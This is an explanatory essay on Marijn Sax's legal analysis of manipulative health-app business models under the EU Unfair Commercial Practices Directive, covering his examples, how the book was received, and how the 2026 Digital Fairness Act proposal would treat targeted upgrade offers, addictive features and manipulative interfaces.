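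Sax's example is a set of Headspace meditations called "Coping with Cancer". Selling them is not objectionable in itself, and they may help. But if Headspace used its data to identify users with cancer in the family and target them with paid offers, Sax thinks it could easily cross the line. He has no evidence that Headspace did so, and he admits that the line is harder to see when the condition is less serious. He also thinks the setting matters. Telling users that "your friends benefitted from" something may be ordinary business in a game that sells virtual coins, but undue influence in an app that has won its users' trust by talking about their health.

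Sax prefers this route because an authority could order the company to stop the targeting, whereas the rules on misleading practices would mostly require the company to explain what it was doing.

### An upgrade offer on a bad evening

Suppose a weight-loss app's data show that one user weighs herself repeatedly on evenings when she has skipped a workout, and that people who do this are unusually likely to buy. At 9:30 on one such evening, the app offers her the premium plan for €40 a year with the message "You can still turn this week around." The price is correct and the message is clearly an offer. Sax and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which Ella feels guilty on the couch after work just as her app offers her a discount on a yoga magazine.

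The UCPD covers the offer, because buying a subscription is a transactional decision however that term is read. The blacklist doesn't prohibit the offer, though it would if the app falsely said that the price was available only that night (item 7), and it might if the app kept sending offers she did not want (item 26). It is also hard to call the offer misleading, since she knows the seller, the product and the price. A regulator would have to argue that the reason she received it that evening is material information. Sax would like providers to disclose such techniques, but Article 7 doesn't clearly require them to.

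Undue influence is more promising. The company has the data and probably her trust, and it chose the time because she was likely to feel bad about her body. If it did so for its own gain and without regard for her interests, Sax would say it had exploited a position of power. On the traditional view, she is an average consumer who can ignore an advertisement, but Sax's average consumer is more human and might well be swayed by it at such a moment.

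The difficulty is showing "pressure". Sax argues at length that providers have power and can exploit it, but he says much less about how they apply pressure. He observes that harassment and coercion work only if the target feels them, while undue influence may be more subtle, so it is unclear how an influence she does not notice could put pressure on her. She can also close the message without any bad consequence. Under Recital 6, the rules do not affect accepted marketing that influences people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. In Sax's favour, the definition does not confine pressure to threats, and a company can take advantage of the pressure that someone already puts on herself. A court could accept this argument, more readily if the app sent the offer five times or mentioned her weight, but a single polite message would be a weak case.

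Sax also understates how hard it is to show the required effect. He calls it a "low hurdle", a phrase Thomas Wilhelmsson used about misleading practices. For aggressive practices, Article 8 also requires the impairment of free choice to be significant. A well-timed discount that raises sales from 3% to 4% has changed some decisions, but it may not have significantly impaired anyone's freedom of choice.

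The general clause might be a better way to challenge the offer, because it doesn't require pressure. Commentators treat the clause as a last resort, but Sax thinks they underestimate it. He would read professional diligence in this field as close to a duty of care. A provider would breach that duty by using data that reveal people's weaknesses purely to increase retention, engagement and conversion, since it could foresee that it might exploit those weaknesses. This would cover a company that adopts the winning version in an A/B test without asking why it won. The company's best defence would be that its competitors do the same, because Article 2(h) ties diligence to honest market practice and good faith in the trader's field. A judge could answer that a common practice is not necessarily honest. A code of conduct would make the standard more definite, but health apps had none when Sax wrote.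 The Commission had supported work on a privacy code from 2014, but the code never won approval.

Sax also considers adding a blacklist item that would ban providers from targeting people's fears and insecurities about health for commercial ends. A well-worded ban would settle the case of the upgrade offer, but he doubts it could be worded well enough, since blacklist items have to be short and specific and there is no agreement on what counts as a health concern.

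### How could a regulator prove it?

Under EU rules, a regulator does not need to find a user who lost money. It is enough that a practice is likely to change decisions, but the regulator would still have to show what the company was doing. A screenshot of the €40 offer would not show whether everyone received it or only people who had weighed themselves three times that evening. Sax says that corporate secrecy makes it almost impossible to find out whether Headspace can do what its job advertisements describe.

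Article 12 allows authorities to demand evidence for a trader's factual claims. If the company behind the weight-loss app promised never to use weigh-ins for marketing, it might have to prove that it kept the promise, but without such a promise there would be no claim to prove. Otherwise, national law determines who has to prove what. A regulator would probably need the company's own records, especially the rule that selected who got the offer and the results of any tests behind it. Those records would also help show what the company knew, which matters because Article 9 refers to circumstances "of which the trader is aware". Intent therefore remains partly relevant, though knowledge is easier to prove than a wish to exploit.

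### Sax's recommendations

Besides these broader readings of the law, Sax's concluding chapter makes two practical suggestions. One is that health apps should move from the freemium model towards something like longer subscriptions. Once a user has paid for a year, the provider has less reason to keep looking for weaknesses it can exploit to bring her back every day. Sax concedes that a subscription business still has to recruit people and could manipulate them into signing up. It also has to get them to renew, and most people who stop opening an app will presumably stop paying for it. Low demand is another problem. According to *Influence of the Business Revenue, Recommendation, and Provider Models*, a study of health app adoption in three countries, consumers do not want to spend much on health apps, which is why so many of the apps depend on advertising.

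Sax also suggests that national consumer authorities start bringing cases, for instance over undue influence. He expects people to dispute where the authorities draw the line between helping users and exploiting them, and would welcome that debate.

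## How was the book received, and how has EU law changed since?

Reviews of the book are hard to find, so how other scholars have used its argument is better evidence of its reception. Rossmaier, Saghai and Brey (2023), in *Commercial mHealth Apps and the Providers’ Responsibility for Hope*, offer a substantial example independent of Sax's supervisors and examiners. They ask whether self-tracking apps raise hopes they cannot fulfil, and studied what Fitbit, the weight-loss app Arise and the period tracker Flo promised on their websites. Arise, for instance, promised "amazing results in little time". An inflated hope makes a good result seem more certain than the evidence warrants, while a false hope has no evidence behind it.

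Rossmaier and colleagues adopt Sax's 2021 account of why the health app business depends on engagement. They add that people with eating disorders are economically "desirable users", because they can come to use an app addictively. In their view, an app's design and business model can together take unfair advantage of vulnerable users, whether or not anyone intends this.

This avoids the problem A/B tests pose for Sax's definition, though partly because Rossmaier and colleagues are describing a different wrong. Sax is concerned with what a provider does to someone's decision-making, while they are concerned with whether some groups end up without enough health, self-determination or other elements of a decent life. Someone who lacks the skills to benefit from an app may suffer this kind of injustice even if nobody has manipulated her. Rossmaier and colleagues argue that providers must not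 hinder users from reaching a sufficient level of well-being, even though providers are not responsible for the existence of eating disorders.

Rossmaier and colleagues also cite a study of 1,011,008 users of a commercial weight-loss app, in which 45% quit after 3.6 days and 3% were still using it after 176 days. They infer that the app had disappointed people's hopes, though some may have lost interest. They admit that there is little research on whether users believe what providers promise. Sax's claim about trust, that people stop questioning an app they have relied on for months, can apply only to those who stay. They were a small minority in this study, but they are the users a freemium provider most wants to keep.

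### Sax's later work on digital vulnerability

Sax took the argument further with Natali Helberger, who had supervised the dissertation, and Hans Micklitz, who had examined it, so their joint work isn't independent support for the book. The first result was *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a report for BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. IViR, the institute where Sax works, listed it on 9 March 2021, about two weeks before he defended the dissertation. In January 2022, Sax published an article, *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, with Helberger, Micklitz and the communication scientist Joanna Strycharz.

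Both develop the idea of "digital vulnerability". Sax and his co-authors attribute vulnerability to the consumer's relationship with a company, rather than to traits such as age. The company controls the environment she is in, records how she reacts to it and can keep changing it. On this view, everyone in a digital market is vulnerable, because such a company can learn how to influence anyone.

The book made the more cautious claim that regular users of health apps may be vulnerable. The wider claim that everyone is vulnerable has a practical advantage, because a regulator would no longer need to identify a vulnerable group before protecting it. But if everyone is vulnerable, a judge can't use the word to explain why a woman with an eating disorder needs more protection from a calorie counter than her neighbour does, and the law would need another way to make that distinction.

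Sax later won a Dutch research grant to study the regulation of manipulative digital environments in general. In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam in December 2023, he gave shopping sites and Netflix as examples. He said he was susceptible to manipulation even though he knew how it worked, which is consistent with his view that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In 2024 he co-edited a BEUC volume on digital fairness, which opens with *Digital Vulnerability and Manipulation in the Emerging Digital Framework* (2024).

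By 2026 Sax was asking for new legislation. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive design "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models", which extends the book's diagnosis of health apps to digital services generally. Their policy brief, published by the DSA Observatory (2026), says that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, does not address addictive design as such, and that its rules on systemic risks and dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights against platforms. Sax had never claimed that the UCPD was a complete answer, but his book tried to show how much it could do if courts read it well. The brief puts much more weight on changing the law.

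### New readings of the old directive

Some of Sax's readings of the UCPD gained official support before anyone proposed to replace the directive. The Commission's guidance of December 2021 treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. It also says that a trader who uses information about consumers' vulnerabilities for commercial purposes may be exercising undue influence, which is much the same reading that Sax had argued for. One of its examples is a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and chooses that moment to show them emotional advertising. However, the guidance does not bind judges, and undue influence is easier to establish for a vulnerable teenager than for an adult who has skipped a workout.

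The Court of Justice ruled on the concept of the average consumer on 14 November 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Court kept the existing definition but added that it does not rule out that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a person's capacity to decide. It also held that presenting the two offers together is not always aggressive or unfair.

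The judgment supports the more modest of Sax's two options, making the average consumer more like a real person. A health app's lawyer can no longer answer every complaint by saying that the average consumer is immune to biases. But a regulator would still have to show that a particular design was likely to distort that consumer's behaviour.

In October 2024 the European Commission published a "Fitness Check", its evaluation of how the UCPD and two other consumer directives had worked between 2017 and 2023. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the evaluation found that the directives were still necessary and that their reliance on broad principles had served a varied market well, but that they left gaps and legal uncertainty. This gives some support to Sax's decision to work with the UCPD's general terms, but casts some doubt on the hope that reinterpreting them would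 be enough. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that consumer law often prohibited deceptive design already, yet the practices spread because regulators had to go through a complex assessment to establish that each one was unfair.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give German scholars' first reactions in *Digitalregeln*. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years. It keeps the substance of the general clause, the blacklist and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, so an authority could still use Sax's argument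 about undue influence. It also adds a chapter of specific rules for digital markets.

These rules matter for health apps partly because other laws do not cover many of them. Health Action International's *Health, Wellbeing, and Consumer Protection in the Era of AI* explains that apps sold as "wellness" products often fall outside the EU's rules on medical devices, though general consumer law still applies. One of its examples is Whoop, a wearable device that estimates blood pressure and carries a disclaimer that it is not a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration warned the company that it was promoting an unregulated medical device.

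The draft fully matches Sax's view on one point. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) makes continued use of a service a transactional decision. If this becomes law, a freemium provider could not argue that a feature designed to bring people back every day falls outside the rules because nobody pays for it.

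The draft only partly covers the kinds of vulnerability that concern Sax. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 5(3) would keep disability, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability and add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The quoted words come from the UCPD's list of factors for judging aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, as Sax wanted. But Sax's examples include a man who feels lonely on a Friday evening, and a court may well decide that this is not grave enough. A cancer diagnosis in the family would be a much stronger case.

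Some politicians would go further. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, told the Parliament's consumer committee that companies can deceive most people online and that everyone is at risk. Domínguez de Olazábal also objects to the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers, and cites the 2021 BEUC report that Sax co-wrote as an example of what academics have long argued. This links his work directly to the debate about the act, but it does not show that he influenced the Commission, whose own explanation refers to the Fitness Check, its political mandate and resolutions of the European Parliament.

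### Manipulative interfaces and addictive features

Sax had found it hard to fit a whole manipulative environment into the UCPD. Article 10 of the draft would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and not to practices the UCPD covers. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the maker of a meditation app that sells only its own courses.

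This is close to what Sax was looking for, since it concerns the design of an environment and its likely effects. A court would still have to decide when an interface manipulates people rather than just persuading them. The draft helps with the familiar cases by blacklisting ten deceptive designs, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. None of those examples describes Sax's harder cases, in which a truthful message reaches someone at a bad moment.

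For addictive features, Article 17 mostly requires that consumers be able to turn them off. It covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, because these can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to such features.

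Ströbele Romero reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the choice by saying that many adults like streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has exercised or practised a language. Sax's account of autonomy partly supports this defence, because a runner may well want a streak to get her out of the house in winter.

The off switch does much less for someone like Jenn, Sax's imaginary compulsive tracker. She would have to turn off the feature that feeds her compulsion, and the provider could keep testing new versions of it until she did. An opt-in rule would protect her better with little inconvenience to the runner, who could switch the streak on. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens, fears that the off switch will become another cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies might treat the switch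 as a legal defence for manipulation. She wants the text to make clear that an addictive feature can still be unlawful under the other articles.

### The upgrade offer under the draft

A weight-loss app's €40 offer to a user who has weighed herself repeatedly after missing a workout would face more rules than it does under the UCPD. Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, which in EU law includes health data. If a court counted the weigh-ins as health data and the offer as advertising, the regulator would not need to prove pressure or a significant loss of freedom. The company might reply that it had looked only at how often she opened the app. The court would then have to decide whether a pattern of use can reveal something about health.

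The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment would have settled the matter with a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits this ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sax had doubted that anyone could write a precise enough ban, even one limited to worries about health. The rule on sensitive data is easier to apply because it depends on what data the company used, but it doesn't cover companies that find consumers' vulnerable moments by other means.

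If the company had also personalised her price, Article 13 might apply. It would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find this out.

Sax suggested that apps move towards longer subscriptions, but providers could manipulate people into signing up for them. The draft also deals with this weakness. Busch and colleagues report that a free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end of the trial. Busch regrets that the rule doesn't cover trials for a token price, such as one euro. A provider could therefore avoid the rule by charging a euro for the trial.

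Sax's other practical suggestion was that national authorities start bringing cases. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), non-EU companies would also have to appoint a legal representative in the EU, which would affect American providers such as Headspace.

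As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text and can change it. The draft would apply 12 months after entering into force, and it is expected to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timeline cited in Busch and colleagues' article. Until then, the UCPD continues to apply to health apps.
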